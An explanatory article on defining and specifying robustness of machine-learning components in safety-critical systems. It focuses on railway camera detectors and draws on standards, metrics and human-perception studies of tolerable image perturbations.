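# AI robustness as performance under foreseeable, semantically insignificant input changes

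## Where the definition comes from and what it leaves out

In safety engineering, a machine-learning component is robust if it keeps performing its task when its input changes in ways that a developer could foresee and that don't affect the correct answer. Examples include rain on a camera lens, grain in an image taken at dusk and a typing error in a question. Engineers call input changes perturbations. Machine-learning components can fail on perturbations that a person would hardly notice. *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (Poretschkin, Schmitz and colleagues, 2023), the German research organisation Fraunhofer's catalogue for assessors, gives the example of an autonomous vehicle that misses pedestrians because of image noise.

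Robustness is also a legal requirement for high-risk AI systems under Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024. But as Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues (2025) point out in *Lost in Vagueness*, the Act contains no parameters, metrics or thresholds for it. Whether a system meets the requirement can therefore depend heavily on which definition the manufacturer and the assessor adopt.

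### From the train to the camera component

To build a camera component that detects people on a railway track, developers collect images of track, mark the people in each one, and run a training procedure that adjusts the component's numerical parameters until its answers fit the marks. Nobody writes down the rule for telling a person from a signal post, so nobody can check it line by line. Data determine what the component does, whereas a conventional program follows written instructions. *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau et al., 2021), a white paper by engineers from Airbus, Renault, the French railway company SNCF and others, identifies this difference as a main difficulty for certification.

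The component is one part of a larger system in which a camera feeds it images, other software decides whether to brake, and the brakes slow the train. Harm happens at the level of the whole train, and safety requirements start there too. Engineers first ask which hazards the train poses and how often each safety function may fail, then what each part must deliver. Railways grade functions by safety integrity level. According to *Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2026), by Lefebvre Renard, Lébé and colleagues at the train maker Alstom, a function at level 1 must keep its hazard rate below 10⁻⁵ per hour, and one at level 4 below 10⁻⁸. On the Copenhagen metro, the interlocking, which keeps trains off conflicting routes, is at level 4, and door control is at level 3.

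This process ends with a requirement that a tester can check on images. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (2021) gives the example that the component shall identify any person in a defined area with an accuracy of at least 0.93. It then adds robustness requirements, for instance that the component perform as required across the range of lighting it will meet in operation.

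Accuracy is measured per image, while the railway hazard rate is measured per hour. Lefebvre Renard and colleagues put the usual accuracy target for AI models at 80 to 99% and conclude that this falls short of the railway levels. By their account, railways use AI only where safety does not depend on it. At an assumed ten images a second, a component that is right 99% of the time is wrong on 360 images an hour. A single wrong image need not cause an accident, since the train can combine successive images and other sensors. But a drop of water on the lens may spoil every image in a row, and then combining them helps much less. Perturbations deserve separate attention partly because they can cause errors in many successive images.

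ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence*, covers the same descent for cars. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published it in December 2024 as a publicly available specification (PAS), a type of document short of a full international standard, and already lists it for revision. It applies to safety-related systems with AI in series-production road vehicles other than mopeds. It builds on two older standards, ISO 26262, which deals with malfunctions, and ISO 21448, which deals with functional insufficiencies. In a functional insufficiency, every part works as built but the result is still not good enough, as when a detector with no hardware fault misses a pedestrian in fog.

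ISO/PAS 8800 doesn't cover hazard analysis. *What's Really Different with AI?* (2025) observes that the specification assumes someone has already analysed the vehicle's safety and written system-level requirements. Any mistake at that level therefore carries over to the component. The specification also doesn't supply finished requirements. According to its introduction, applications vary too much and the field moves too fast for that, so ISO asks each project to argue its own case.

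The last basic concept is the operational design domain: the stated conditions in which a system has to work. For the camera component it might include night running and moderate rain and exclude falling snow. Lefebvre Renard and colleagues cite a German specification of 2025, DIN DKE SPEC 99004, which defines the concept for railways, and they borrow a tidy example from a factory. There, a component looks for welding defects in images, and the experts fixed its domain as a range of brightness, a rotation of the image of up to 30 degrees either way and a shift of the workpiece of up to 5 millimetres. A railway domain is harder to state, because "moderate rain" describes weather and the component receives only pixels. A draft standard that *A Survey of Neural Network Robustness Assessment in Image Recognition* (2024) quotes joins the two sides by defining a domain as a "set of possible inputs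 to a neural network characterized by attributes of the environment". (A neural network is the kind of learnt model behind most image components.)

### The competing definitions

The term "robustness" is older than machine learning, and its meaning varies by field. In statistics, a robust method still gives a usable answer when one of its assumptions, such as that measurement errors follow a bell curve, is slightly wrong. *Robustness* (2019), a Fraunhofer HHI discussion paper on AI in health, quotes the usual reference for this sense, Peter Huber's 1981 book. In software engineering, a robust program carries on correctly when, for example, it receives text where it expected a number or runs on an overloaded machine. *Machine Learning Testing* (2019) reproduces this sense from a glossary of the engineers' association IEEE.

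The definition of robustness that now dominates AI standards comes from ISO/IEC 22989, the general vocabulary for AI. Schnitzer, Kilian and colleagues (2024) quote it in *Landscape of AI safety concerns*, in a safety case for a driverless regional train. Certification engineers tend to refer to "foreseeable" conditions instead, as Delseny and colleagues do in their chapter on robustness. A staff member at the European Union Aviation Safety Agency reviewed that paper, though its content does not bind the reviewers. The newest wording in the table comes from *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (Owotogbe, Nasiri and colleagues, 2026), which used a literature review and a survey of 128 practitioners to work out what a robustness audit needs.

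| Origin | Wording | Changes it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Statistics: Huber, 1981, in Fraunhofer HHI | "insensitivity to small deviations from the assumptions" | Small departures from what the method takes for granted |
| Software engineering: IEEE glossary, in *Machine Learning Testing* | "function correctly in the presence of invalid inputs or stressful environmental conditions" | Inputs the program should never receive, and strain on the system |
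| AI vocabulary: ISO/IEC 22989, 2022, in Schnitzer and colleagues | "maintain their level of performance, as intended by the developers, under any circumstances" | All of them |
| Certification: Delseny and colleagues, 2021 | "all foreseeable operating conditions" (a phrase, not a full definition) | Those a developer could anticipate |
| Auditing: Owotogbe and colleagues, 2026 | "maintain specified acceptable behaviour when relevant inputs or operating conditions change" | Those somebody has named as relevant |

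The phrase "any circumstances" is widely used. Tamponi and colleagues find it in ISO/IEC TR 24029-1, a technical report on neural networks that Europe has adopted, and Lefebvre Renard and colleagues apply it to trains. It can also apply to cars, because ISO/PAS 8800 takes its AI terms from ISO/IEC 22989 unless they conflict with a safety definition. In the version that Schnitzer and colleagues quote, the words "as intended by the developers" let developers choose the level of performance but don't limit the circumstances. An ISO/IEC draft of a later part of the 24029 series uses the narrower phrase "locally varying conditions".

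Machine-learning researchers often use a narrower, more exact definition. A component with output f(x) for an image x is robust at x, up to a size c, if f(x + δ) = f(x) for every perturbation δ smaller than c. Lefebvre Renard and colleagues give this as the usual form of a certificate, a mathematical guarantee for a single input. The formula doesn't include the correct answer, so a component that misses a person in the clean image and under every small perturbation still satisfies it. Strictly speaking, this property is stability, which is not enough for a safety engineer.

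### Why "any circumstances" cannot be tested

Suppose a railway requires the camera component to detect people under any circumstances. No number of successful tests could prove that it meets this requirement, because the possible circumstances are endless, though a single failure would prove that it doesn't. Owotogbe and colleagues stress that evidence from one type of change does not establish robustness under another, so a good result with artificial noise doesn't show that the component can detect people in fog.

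Schnitzer and colleagues met the same difficulty when they applied the phrase in a real project, though their component detects the track rather than people. They quote ISO/IEC 22989, then define which circumstances count. They exclude deliberate attacks, after a risk analysis rated the likelihood as negligible, and derive a list of conditions from the operational design domain: sensor noise, bad light, dirt or droplets on the lens, bad weather, partly hidden objects and geometrical changes to the image. They write that robustness in general is impractical to measure, but becomes measurable once the conditions are stated. They also admit that it is hard to show such a list is complete.

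A less obvious defect in the phrase is that some circumstances *should* change the component's output. If a person steps off the track between two images, the detector's answer must change. A detector that never changed its output would withstand everything and be useless. Limiting the definition to small changes does not fix this. Tamponi and colleagues start from the common intuition that small changes in input should cause small changes in output, and immediately have to ask what counts as small and which output is meant. A person far down the line may occupy only a few dozen pixels, so erasing that person barely changes the image but reverses the right answer.

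The definition narrows "any circumstances" by two conditions, and each removes one of these defects. Considering only foreseeable changes replaces an endless list with one that somebody can write down and test. Requiring the changes to be semantically insignificant, meaning that the correct output stays the same, excludes cases in which the component's output should change. This second condition also reduces the work of testing, because a tester can take an image in which someone has already marked the people, add noise or blur, and compare the component's scores on the two versions using the same marks. The comparison is fair only if those marks are still correct for the altered image. *Machine Learning Testing* also defines robustness by the difference between a system's performance before and after a perturbation, though it includes perturbations of the training program and the software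 framework, which are not changes to the input.

The definition is best read as combining two conditions with different origins. Foreseeability comes from safety engineering and law; the AI Act, for example, requires providers to identify foreseeable risks. Semantic insignificance comes more from machine-learning research, where a model that is misled by an adversarial example, an input altered on purpose to mislead it, has made an error because the correct answer has not changed. Poretschkin and colleagues come closest to combining the two conditions. Their catalogue treats robustness as coping with minor changes that the application is expected to handle within its domain. "Expected" covers much of what "foreseeable" means, but "minor" is a weaker substitute for "semantically insignificant", as the example of the distant person on the track shows.

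### Its neighbours, and the gaps that remain

Robustness is easily confused with accuracy, generalisation and the detection of inputs outside the domain. Accuracy is how often the camera component is right on a given set of images. Generalisation is whether it stays right on new images, such as a stretch of line absent from the training data. Robustness concerns what happens to its answer when rain or blur disturbs an image it would otherwise handle. Detection is recognising inputs outside the domain. If the domain excludes snow, the system should recognise snow and raise an alarm, whatever the component would have answered. A component may do well on one of these and badly on another, so Poretschkin and colleagues assess reliability in standard cases, robustness and the interception of errors under separate headings. ISO's documents separate these properties less strictly. According to *A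 Survey of Neural Network Robustness Assessment in Image Recognition*, one includes the handling of unknown data in robustness, and others link robustness to "atypical" data, which blurs the line with both generalisation and detection.

Some safety engineers think the line between robustness and generalisation is artificial anyway. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (2025) contends that failures under perturbation go back to a poor definition of the domain and of how often each kind of input occurs in it. Aviation already treats a lack of robustness in conventional software as a defect in the requirements. On this view, developers should put aberrant and extreme inputs into the domain from the start. The tolerable probability of failure, R, then splits into two shares,

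R = R(robustness) + R(remainder),

where the first covers failures related to robustness and the second covers everything else. This is a proposal for future work, and the paper does not carry it out for a real component.

The point seems right in principle, because if the test images contained rain on the lens exactly as often as it occurs on the railway, failing in rain would simply be inaccuracy. But an overall error rate can hide how often the component fails in rain. If rain disturbs 1% of images and the component fails to find the person in half of those, rain accounts for only half a percentage point of the overall error rate. A separate robustness requirement makes the 50% failure rate in rain visible.

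The definition needs a limit on how strong a perturbation may be, but its wording does not set one. For example, any railway engineer could foresee mud completely covering a lens, and the correct answer does not change because the person on the track is still there. This case meets both conditions, but no component can find a person in a black image.

The definition also drops part of the older software sense of robustness. A corrupted image file that shows nothing has no right answer to preserve, so handling invalid inputs belongs under the detection of inputs outside the domain rather than under robustness. Fraunhofer HHI considered Huber's sense too narrow for deep learning, where people often don't know what assumptions they are making. Its broader definition also includes systems that handle a change "benignly", for example by telling a human operator that something unusual has happened.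 Under the two-condition definition, a camera component that reports in heavy rain that it can no longer see is not robust, because it has stopped performing, even though the train that slows down in response may be safe.

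## What a robustness requirement must state

A robustness requirement must state which performance must hold, under which perturbations, up to what amplitude, and how much loss is acceptable. A tester needs this information to decide whether the camera component has passed. For rain, the requirement must therefore specify how heavy the rain may be, which a definition of robustness can leave open.

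### The parts of a requirement

Freiesleben and Grote (2023), in *Beyond generalization*, treat robustness as a relation with four parts. The target is the thing that should stay stable, such as the share of people that the camera component finds. The modifier is the thing that changes, here the input image. The domain is the set of changes that count, for example any rain up to a stated rate, and the tolerance is how far the target may move. In slightly simplified symbols, the target T is robust if

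d(T, Tₘ) ≤ α for every m in D,

where Tₘ is the value of the target once somebody has set the modifier to m, d is the distance between the two values, D is the domain and α is the tolerance. "Domain" is narrower here than in "operational design domain", which covers the whole place of use.

Freiesleben and Grote define robustness by what would happen to the target if an intervention changed the modifier. A railway could not measure this just by comparing the component's scores on rainy and dry days, because rainy days are also darker and fewer people walk near the track, so the difference would mix several causes. A robustness claim can be true or false even if nobody carries out the intervention. Freiesleben and Grote add that D needs limits, because every model's performance drops under some conditions.

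Tamponi and colleagues build on this analysis and divide it into two questions. "Robustness of what" concerns the performance that must stay stable, and "robustness to what" concerns the perturbations. The first question is hard because metrics are not interchangeable. Precision is the share of a component's detections that are correct, and recall is the share of the people present that it detects. In one of their examples, a filter that selects harmless videos for children needs high precision, since showing a harmful video is worse than leaving out harmless ones. A shop that wants to catch most shoplifters may accept false alarms to increase recall.

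A robustness requirement must name the metric to be maintained. For a system that detects people on the railway, droplets on the lens could lower recall by hiding people, or precision by creating shapes that resemble people. A missed person may die, while a false detection makes the train brake unnecessarily. If the requirement only demands that "performance" be maintained, the tester can report whichever metric did not drop.

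A robustness requirement must state the baseline performance from which the tolerated deviation is measured. Tamponi and colleagues assume a trained and tested system whose performance in standard conditions is known, and they set the tolerable deviation from that baseline according to the risk of the application. Freiesleben and Grote likewise expect a lower tolerance for a model that supports clinical decisions than for one that detects emails from fraudulent academic publishers.

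A complete requirement for the camera component might read: "On images from the operational design domain, with rain at any rate up to 10 millimetres an hour, the component shall detect at least 93% of the people within 200 metres, and its detection rate shall be at most 2 percentage points lower than on the same images without rain." The numbers are placeholders, and finding defensible ones is a separate problem.

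ISO/IEC DIS 24029-3, a December 2025 draft standard on statistical tests of neural networks, covers most of these parts. Under the draft, developers should describe the type, variability and intensity of the perturbations and justify the description. They must also fix the threshold before the assessment, since a threshold chosen afterwards could be set to whatever score the component reached. Voting on the draft closed on 28 April 2026, but ISO/IEC still listed it as under development in mid-2026, so the wording may change.

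### Average, worst case and probability of failure

Two requirements with the same parts can differ in how they combine test results. Take an image x and add rain of amplitude a, up to the highest amplitude A the requirement covers. Let e(x, a) be 1 if the component's answer is wrong and 0 if it is right.

An average requirement limits the share of wrong answers over all images and amplitudes together:

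mean over x and a of e(x, a) ≤ ε.

A worst-case requirement counts an image as lost if any permitted amplitude leads to a wrong answer:

mean over x of [max over a ≤ A of e(x, a)] ≤ ε.

With ε = 0, the component must be right on every image at every amplitude. A requirement that bounds the probability of failure treats the rain as random and applies to each image separately:

P(e(x, a) = 1) ≤ p for every x,

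where a varies as it does in the place of use. The ISO/IEC draft uses the worst-case form to measure robustness to adversarial examples. It includes the probability form under the name "statistical reliability engineering": a network counts as robust around an input if the estimated chance of failure there is below a critical level.

The choice of formula can decide which component passes. Suppose testers run three components on 100 images, each at ten equally likely rain intensities. Each component gives 1,000 answers and gets 20 of them wrong.

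| Component | Where the 20 errors fall | Average error | Error at the worst amplitude | Images lost at some amplitude | Highest failure rate on one image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | The same 2 images at all ten amplitudes | 2% | 2% | 2% | 100% |
| B | 20 images, 2 at each amplitude | 2% | 2% | 20% | 10% |
| C | 20 images, all in the heaviest rain | 2% | 20% | 20% | 10% |

With a limit of 5%, all three pass the average requirement, but only A passes the worst-case requirement. If no image may fail more than 10% of the time, B and C pass and A fails.

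The average requirement guarantees the least, because it holds only for the mix of images and amplitudes in the test. Suppose the railway also runs through a wet valley where the heaviest rain affects half of all images instead of a tenth. Component C's error rate would be 10% there, up from 2%, even though the component itself hasn't changed.

The worst-case requirement doesn't depend on how often each amplitude occurs, so the valley makes no difference to it. But testing alone can't show that a component meets it over a continuous range, since rain at 7.3 millimetres an hour may cause an error on an image that the component handled at 7 and at 8. Only a certificate can rule out such errors, and one can't always be computed. Freiesleben and Grote contrast robustness with uncertainty quantification, which weights each scenario by its likelihood. A single outlier can therefore break robustness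 while the estimated uncertainty stays low. When the target is an overall score, their formula is slightly milder than the worst-case requirement above, because it takes the worst amplitude but averages over images at that amplitude. By that measure, B's error rate is 2% and C's is 20%.

A bound on the probability of failure allows rare errors but limits their probability on every image, so good results elsewhere can't make up for a place on the line where the component always misses people. Somebody has to state how the rain varies, and the guarantee depends on that statement being accurate. Sampling also leaves some doubt. The ISO/IEC draft notes that these statistical methods are not sound in the technical sense. They can find counterexamples, but finding none doesn't prove that none exist.

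Even an average takes many images to check. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* calculates the number for a component that detects no-entry signs for taxiing aircraft. The aim is that the measured error rate should be off by more than ε = 0.012 with a probability δ of at most 0.001. The number of independent images must then be at least

N = ln(2/δ) / (2ε²) ≈ 26,400.

The formula works for any distribution of inputs, so it is pessimistic, as the paper acknowledges. Halving ε quadruples N. If each amplitude of rain has its own limit, each needs a sample of this size, but testers can reuse the same scenes with different amounts of rain added.

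### Performance drop and stability

The ISO/IEC draft has separate tests for performance drop and stability. Performance drop is the difference between the scores with and without a perturbation, while stability requires each individual answer to stay the same.

An invented example separates them. The camera component has to report for each of 100 images whether a person is on the track, and it is right on 95. After the testers add noise, it is right on 93. Six answers that were right have become wrong, and four that were wrong have become right. With w for newly wrong answers and r for newly right ones,

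performance drop = w − r = 6 − 4 = 2 points,

changed answers = w + r = 6 + 4 = 10.

The component passes a requirement that allows a drop of 3 points and fails one that allows 5 changed answers in 100. The drop can't be larger than the share of answers that change, so a limit on changed answers also limits the drop. A limit on the drop doesn't limit changed answers in the same way. A component that gets 20 questions wrong before the noise and 20 different questions wrong after it has a drop of zero, although 40 of its answers have changed.

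Which requirement serves safety better depends on the six new errors. If they are missed people, and the four corrections are false alarms that disappeared, the component has become more dangerous than a 2-point drop suggests. Measuring the drop in recall instead of overall accuracy would reveal this. A stability requirement also reveals a problem, but it counts the four corrections against the component. That is partly reasonable, because an answer that flips under faint noise depended on details unrelated to the person, even if the flip made it correct. For the railway, the most useful number may be w itself: the component lost 6 of its 95 correct answers, or 6.3%. Neither requirement limits w directly, although the stability limit caps it.

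The drop also doesn't show how well the component performs overall. A component that finds 60% of people in dry weather and 59% in rain has a drop of only one point. Freiesleben and Grote think analyzing robustness is meaningful only if a model already performs well enough in ordinary conditions. A requirement can enforce this by setting a minimum score under perturbation as well as a limit on the drop, as the invented rain requirement does.

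Stability requires invariant output, which is wrong when the correct output changes with the input. If vibration shifts the image by ten pixels, for example, the box that the component draws around a person should shift too. For such cases, the ISO/IEC draft includes a looser property, sensitivity, which allows the output to vary within a stated neighbourhood.

The two measures need different data. Testers need labelled images to measure a drop, but the perturbed and unperturbed sets can show different scenes. To measure stability, they need pairs of images that differ only in the perturbation, but no labels. The draft takes one example from CheckList, a method for testing language software, in which the tester swaps neighbouring characters in a sentence to imitate typing errors and checks whether the output changes. A camera can't record the same moment both wet and dry, so a stability test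 for rain usually needs artificial rain. A drop test can use real rain, but the rainy and dry images may differ in other ways. Schnitzer and colleagues warn about this in comparisons between datasets, which should match in their other attributes, such as the proportion of images with objects on the rails.

The draft gives each measure its own pass rule. For stability and similar properties, the tester compares the share of failed test cases with a threshold. For the drop, the rule compares performance on in-domain and out-of-domain data. That wording fits the railway poorly, because rain is inside the domain if the operational design domain includes it. The draft's examples of perturbations for drop tests include weather and lighting, so the rule is probably meant to compare performance under ordinary and perturbed conditions.

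### How complete published requirements are

Published examples tend to omit some of these parts. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* tells developers to write both performance and robustness requirements, and illustrates robustness with lighting and pose. In *Robustness Requirement Coverage using a Situation Coverage Approach for Vision-based AI Systems*, Shahbeigi, Proma and colleagues (2025), who share an author with AMLAS, prefer a single performance requirement with a list of conditions. Schnitzer and colleagues derive three "verifiable requirements" (VR3.1 to VR3.3) for the track detector of their driverless train. VR3.1 calls for a documented, expert-approved argument for excluding deliberate attacks, which helps limit the list of perturbations but gives nothing to measure.

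| Requirement | Performance | Perturbations | Range | Tolerance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AMLAS, lighting | "As required" | Lighting | "Defined range", without values | That of the performance requirements |
| AMLAS, pose | Identify a person | Pose of the person | Every pose | None |
| Shahbeigi and colleagues | Identify pedestrians near a crossing 50 metres ahead, in the correct position | Camera faults such as dirt and scratches | Combinations of states such as "low" and "high" | None |
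| Schnitzer and colleagues, VR3.2 | Overlap score | Six listed conditions | None | A minimum score per condition, without values |
| Schnitzer and colleagues, VR3.3 | Overlap score | Weaknesses that a search has found | None | One minimum score, without a value |

The lighting requirement in AMLAS relies on the performance requirements next to it, including an accuracy of at least 0.93 in identifying people. It doesn't specify whether the 0.93 must hold on average over the range of lighting or at each level. Suppose 90% of images come from daylight, where the component is right 95% of the time, and 10% from dusk, where it is right 75% of the time. The average is exactly 93%, so the component passes if the requirement applies to the average but fails if it applies at each level. Elsewhere AMLAS gives an example data requirement that lists sunlight, cloud, country roads lit by headlights and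 urban street lighting. These categories would help fill in the "defined range", but a tester would still need to know how dark an unlit road may be.

The pose requirement is that the component must identify a person "irrespective of their pose with respect to the camera". Taken literally, this is a worst-case requirement, which is hard to reconcile with an accuracy of 0.93. It could also mean 93% accuracy in each pose. Pose is a borderline case of a perturbation, because testers can add noise to an existing image but need a new image to test a person lying across the rails. AMLAS can include pose because it defines robustness broadly, as performing well on inputs that are similar to the training data but different from them. AMLAS presents both sentences as illustrations and leaves each project to complete them.

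Shahbeigi and colleagues state the conditions much more explicitly. Their requirement must hold under every condition in a named part of a grid, where each row is one combination of camera faults. For faults that arise in use, such as a misplaced sensor, contaminants, obstructions and scratches, the grid has 108 rows. An assessor can count the combinations a test has covered and see which are missing. The framework combines faults only within each of its five groups, which gives 252 rows in total, whereas combining them across groups would give over 80 million. Even with this limit, Shahbeigi and colleagues say that scalability still needs work.

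A more serious problem is how the framework defines amplitudes. In its example, a lens scratch is "low" if it is "tolerable for AI perception" and "high" if it impairs object detection. This makes the requirement circular, because by definition a component passes if it must work with low scratches and fails if it must work with high ones. Defining "low" and "high" by the scratch itself, for instance by the share of the lens it covers, would avoid this.

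The most complete of these requirements is VR3.2. The track detector marks the pixels of an image that belong to the track, and its score is the overlap with the correct marking: the area that both markings share, divided by the area that at least one of them covers. For each of the six conditions, which run from sensor noise to geometrical changes, testers build a dataset Dᵢ, and the requirement is

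PI(Dᵢ) ≥ vᵢ for every i,

where PI is the average score and vᵢ is the minimum for that condition. Good results in sunshine therefore can't make up for bad ones in fog. A minimum score also stops a detector with a poor baseline from passing merely because it gets no worse. Schnitzer and colleagues want the threshold to reflect how likely and how severe each condition is.

VR3.2 does not state the amplitude of the perturbation. Because real images of many conditions are scarce, testers make the datasets by altering real images, for example in brightness and contrast. A tester who darkens them by 10% and one who darkens them by 60% are both checking the requirement as written, but they may reach opposite verdicts. Under the ISO/IEC draft, the perturbation may be implicit in the data used for a statistical test. In that case, the requirement should at least identify the dataset or state how to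 build it.

VR3.3 is meant to cover conditions that nobody listed. Its goal is for an analysis to have shown no unknown weaknesses in robustness. But it only requires a minimum score on the examples that this analysis produced, so a careless search that finds easy examples makes it easier to pass. VR3.3 is therefore more useful as an instruction to search for weaknesses than as evidence that none remain. Schnitzer and colleagues offer these measurements as an illustration of their method and don't claim that they are sufficient.

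### Whether robustness needs requirements of its own

If robustness failures are really failures to specify the domain, as *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* contends, then separate robustness requirements are superfluous. The argument has a mathematical core. Let Pr(x) be the probability with which input x occurs in operation, and let 1(x) be 1 if the component's answer to x is wrong and 0 otherwise. Then

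P(failure) = Σ 1(x) · Pr(x), summed over all inputs x.

The paper proves that this equals the generalisation error for a component with two possible answers, if every wrong answer counts the same. This sum already includes failures in rain.

Other work gives the argument some support. *From Failure to Alignment* (2026) describes pedestrian detection experiments that vary one condition at a time. It traces failures in 50% fog to a mismatch with the training data and to underspecified visibility assumptions in the operational design domain. It still counts the failures as violations of the requirement, because such fog can plausibly occur in use. Shahbeigi and colleagues agree that performance and robustness belong in one requirement.

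Freiesleben and Grote disagree, arguing that generalisation in the usual sense gives assurance for a static environment, whereas robustness is about what happens when the environment changes. They also make the more practical point that assigning probabilities to conditions of use often makes no sense, or that the information is missing. The sum above will be wrong if its probability of rain is wrong, but a separate minimum score for rain doesn't depend on that probability.

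Even with the right frequencies, an average per image can mislead, as the paper's own sign detector shows. The system takes 12 images as the aircraft approaches a no-entry sign and confirms the sign if the component detects it in at least 6. It therefore fails if the component misses the sign in 7 or more. The safety analysis allows a probability of failure of 0.0002 for each taxi operation, and the paper sets a limit of 10% on misses per image. If misses are independent of one another, the probability of failure is

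Σ C(12, k) · 0.1ᵏ · 0.9¹²⁻ᵏ, for k from 7 to 12, ≈ 0.00005,

where C(12, k) is the number of ways to choose k of the 12 images. That is comfortably within the budget.

Now suppose, as an invented example, that 1% of taxi operations take place entirely in rain, and that the component misses the sign in 50% of images in rain and 9.6% otherwise. The average miss rate is still 10% per image, so the component meets the limit. But in rain, the probability that it misses the sign in at least 7 of the 12 images is about 39%. Over all operations, the system fails with a probability of about 0.0039, roughly twenty times the budget.

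The paper notes that successive images are not independent and requires verification with realistic data. Its requirement for the whole 12-image decision would therefore expose the problem, provided that the test contained enough rainy approaches. The per-image limit, which applies to the learnt model, would not expose it. By the paper's calculation, the budget allows at most about 12.4% misses per image. Applying that limit separately to rainy images would rule out the invented component, whether engineers classify the limit as a performance or a robustness requirement. The separate limit would keep rainy approaches within the budget only if misses within each approach were otherwise independent, and a droplet that stays in one place on the lens could make them dependent.

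## When a change is semantically insignificant

A tester who adds noise to an image and scores the component with the old marks assumes that those marks are still correct. Let O(x) be the correct output for an input x. A perturbation δ is semantically insignificant at x if

O(x + δ) = O(x).

This condition doesn't include the component's output, so running the component can't show whether the condition holds. The difficulty is finding O(x + δ) without having a person relabel every altered image.

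### The task decides

The correct output depends on the task, so the same kind of change can matter for one task and not for another. A car is still a car after someone repaints it from white to blue, but a traffic light that turns from green to red reverses what a driver should do. *SeFaR* (Mozumder, Pasareanu and colleagues, 2026) checks driving models against rules of both kinds. Under one rule, the car must not accelerate if another vehicle of any colour is within 10 metres ahead in the same lane. Under another, the car must accelerate if its lane has a green light and no vehicle is close ahead, so the colour of the light is part of the rule.

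Whether a change is semantically insignificant also depends on what the system outputs. If the railway component only reports whether anyone is on the track, moving a person one metre further along doesn't change the correct answer, but the same move does change it if the component reports the distance to that person.

A change can be semantically insignificant even if it hides an object, since a person hidden by fog is still on the track. How much fog a component must tolerate is a separate question about the amplitude of the change.

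### Why pixel distance misleads

Researchers often treat every change below a certain size as insignificant, which lets them avoid the question of what the correct output is. Measures of size include the ℓ∞ norm (the largest change to any single pixel), the ℓ2 norm (the square root of the sum of the squared changes), and the ℓ0 norm (the number of pixels that change). Calculating these norms requires no information about the task.

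An invented example shows the problem. Take a greyscale image of 1,920 by 1,080 pixels, with brightness from 0 to 255. Brightening every pixel by 10 levels gives an ℓ2 norm of

10 × √2,073,600 = 14,400.

Now erase a distant person who occupies 36 pixels, changing each by 100 levels:

100 × √36 = 600.

The harmless change is 24 times as large as the one that removes the person, so a small distance is neither necessary nor sufficient for a change to be semantically insignificant.

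Two changes to a real photograph can have the same ℓ2 norm even if only one alters what the photograph shows. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) replaced a goldfinch in a photograph with a pineapple. That change had the same ℓ2 norm as random noise that was imperceptible when they added it to the original.

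A better distance measure would not remove the problem entirely. If a measure always placed images with the same correct answer closer together than images with different ones, anyone could always label a new image correctly by copying the label of the nearest known example. Tramèr and colleagues conclude that constructing such a measure is as hard as solving the task itself. Practical measures are therefore approximations and need checking against human judgment or data.

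### A limit measured on people

In *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System*, Hu, Salay and colleagues (2022) argue that if a change to an image doesn't affect a person's decision, it shouldn't affect a vision component's decision either.

They first needed a scale. The setting of an image filter is a poor one, because the same increase in brightness can spoil a bright image and improve a dark one. They measured the effect on the image instead, using two existing measures of image quality. VSNR is infinite when a change is invisible to people. VIF estimates how much visual information survives: it is 1 if the altered image is as good as the original, lower if it is worse and higher if it is better. The visual change Δ between an image x and its altered version x′ is

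Δ(x, x′) = 0 if VSNR = ∞ or VIF > 1, and 1 − VIF otherwise.

Hu and colleagues chose the perturbations with CV-HAZOP, a checklist of hazards in computer vision. Of 50 image transformations in two software collections, 45 matched a hazard on the list, and 31 of those could vary continuously. They kept eight, each for a different hazard: changes to colour channels, contrast and brightness, plus defocus blur, frost, colour jitter, JPEG compression and Gaussian noise.

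About 2,000 people took part through the online platform Amazon Mechanical Turk. Each image appeared for 200 milliseconds, followed by a pattern of noise, and the participant chose "car" or "not car". Nobody saw two versions of the same image. Each transformation was tested on 1,000 pairs of original and altered photographs from the ImageNet collection. Five people judged each image, giving 80,000 judgements across all transformations. A smaller experiment used four of the transformations on CIFAR-10, a collection of low-resolution images.

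Hu and colleagues then sorted the pairs by visual change, smoothed the results and used a statistical test to find where people's performance fell significantly. The range below that point is the human-tolerated range. Its two limits are t₁, where people become less accurate, and t₂, where their answers stop matching the answers to the original images.

| Transformation | ImageNet, t₁ | ImageNet, t₂ | CIFAR-10, t₁ | CIFAR-10, t₂ |
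|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frost | 0.84 | 0.91 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| Contrast | 0.77 | 0.28 | 0.63 | 0.86 |
| JPEG compression | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Gaussian noise | 0.91 | 0.91 | not tested | not tested |
| Colour jitter | 0.48 | 0.48 | not tested | not tested |

People tolerated almost twice as much visual change from noise as from colour jitter, so one limit for all perturbations would be wrong. The limits also differ between the two collections, and Hu and colleagues warn against transferring them. For contrast, it is hard to see why people's answers should become inconsistent at 0.28 on sharp photographs but only at 0.86 on blurry ones. Random subsets with 60% of the images gave similar curves, but two such subsets must share images, so this check is weaker than repeating the experiment.

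Two requirements follow from the limits. Correctness-preservation compares accuracy:

accuracy on altered images with Δ ≤ t₁ ≥ accuracy on the originals.

Prediction-preservation compares answers before and after the change:

share of answers kept for Δ ≤ t₂ ≥ share of answers kept for barely altered images.

Correctness-preservation allows no drop in performance. Prediction-preservation is a form of stability, and for frost on ImageNet photographs it covers visual changes up to 0.91. Both requirements apply on average.

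### How the models did

Hu and colleagues tested 13 trained image classifiers on recognising cars, and none met the requirements with 95% confidence. This result sounds worse than it is because the test was so strict. Gaussian noise lowered the accuracy of ResNet50, a widely used model, by 0.45 percentage points, with a standard deviation of 0.61 points. A model passed only if its drop plus 1.645 standard deviations was zero or less. With that much variation, a model would have to be about one point more accurate on noisy images than on clean ones, which was impossible for ResNet50 because it already scored 99.5% on the clean ones.

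On ImageNet photographs, accuracy fell by about half a percentage point at most. On CIFAR-10, one model lost 8 points when the contrast changed. The models date from 2022 or earlier, so the figures are weak evidence about current ones.

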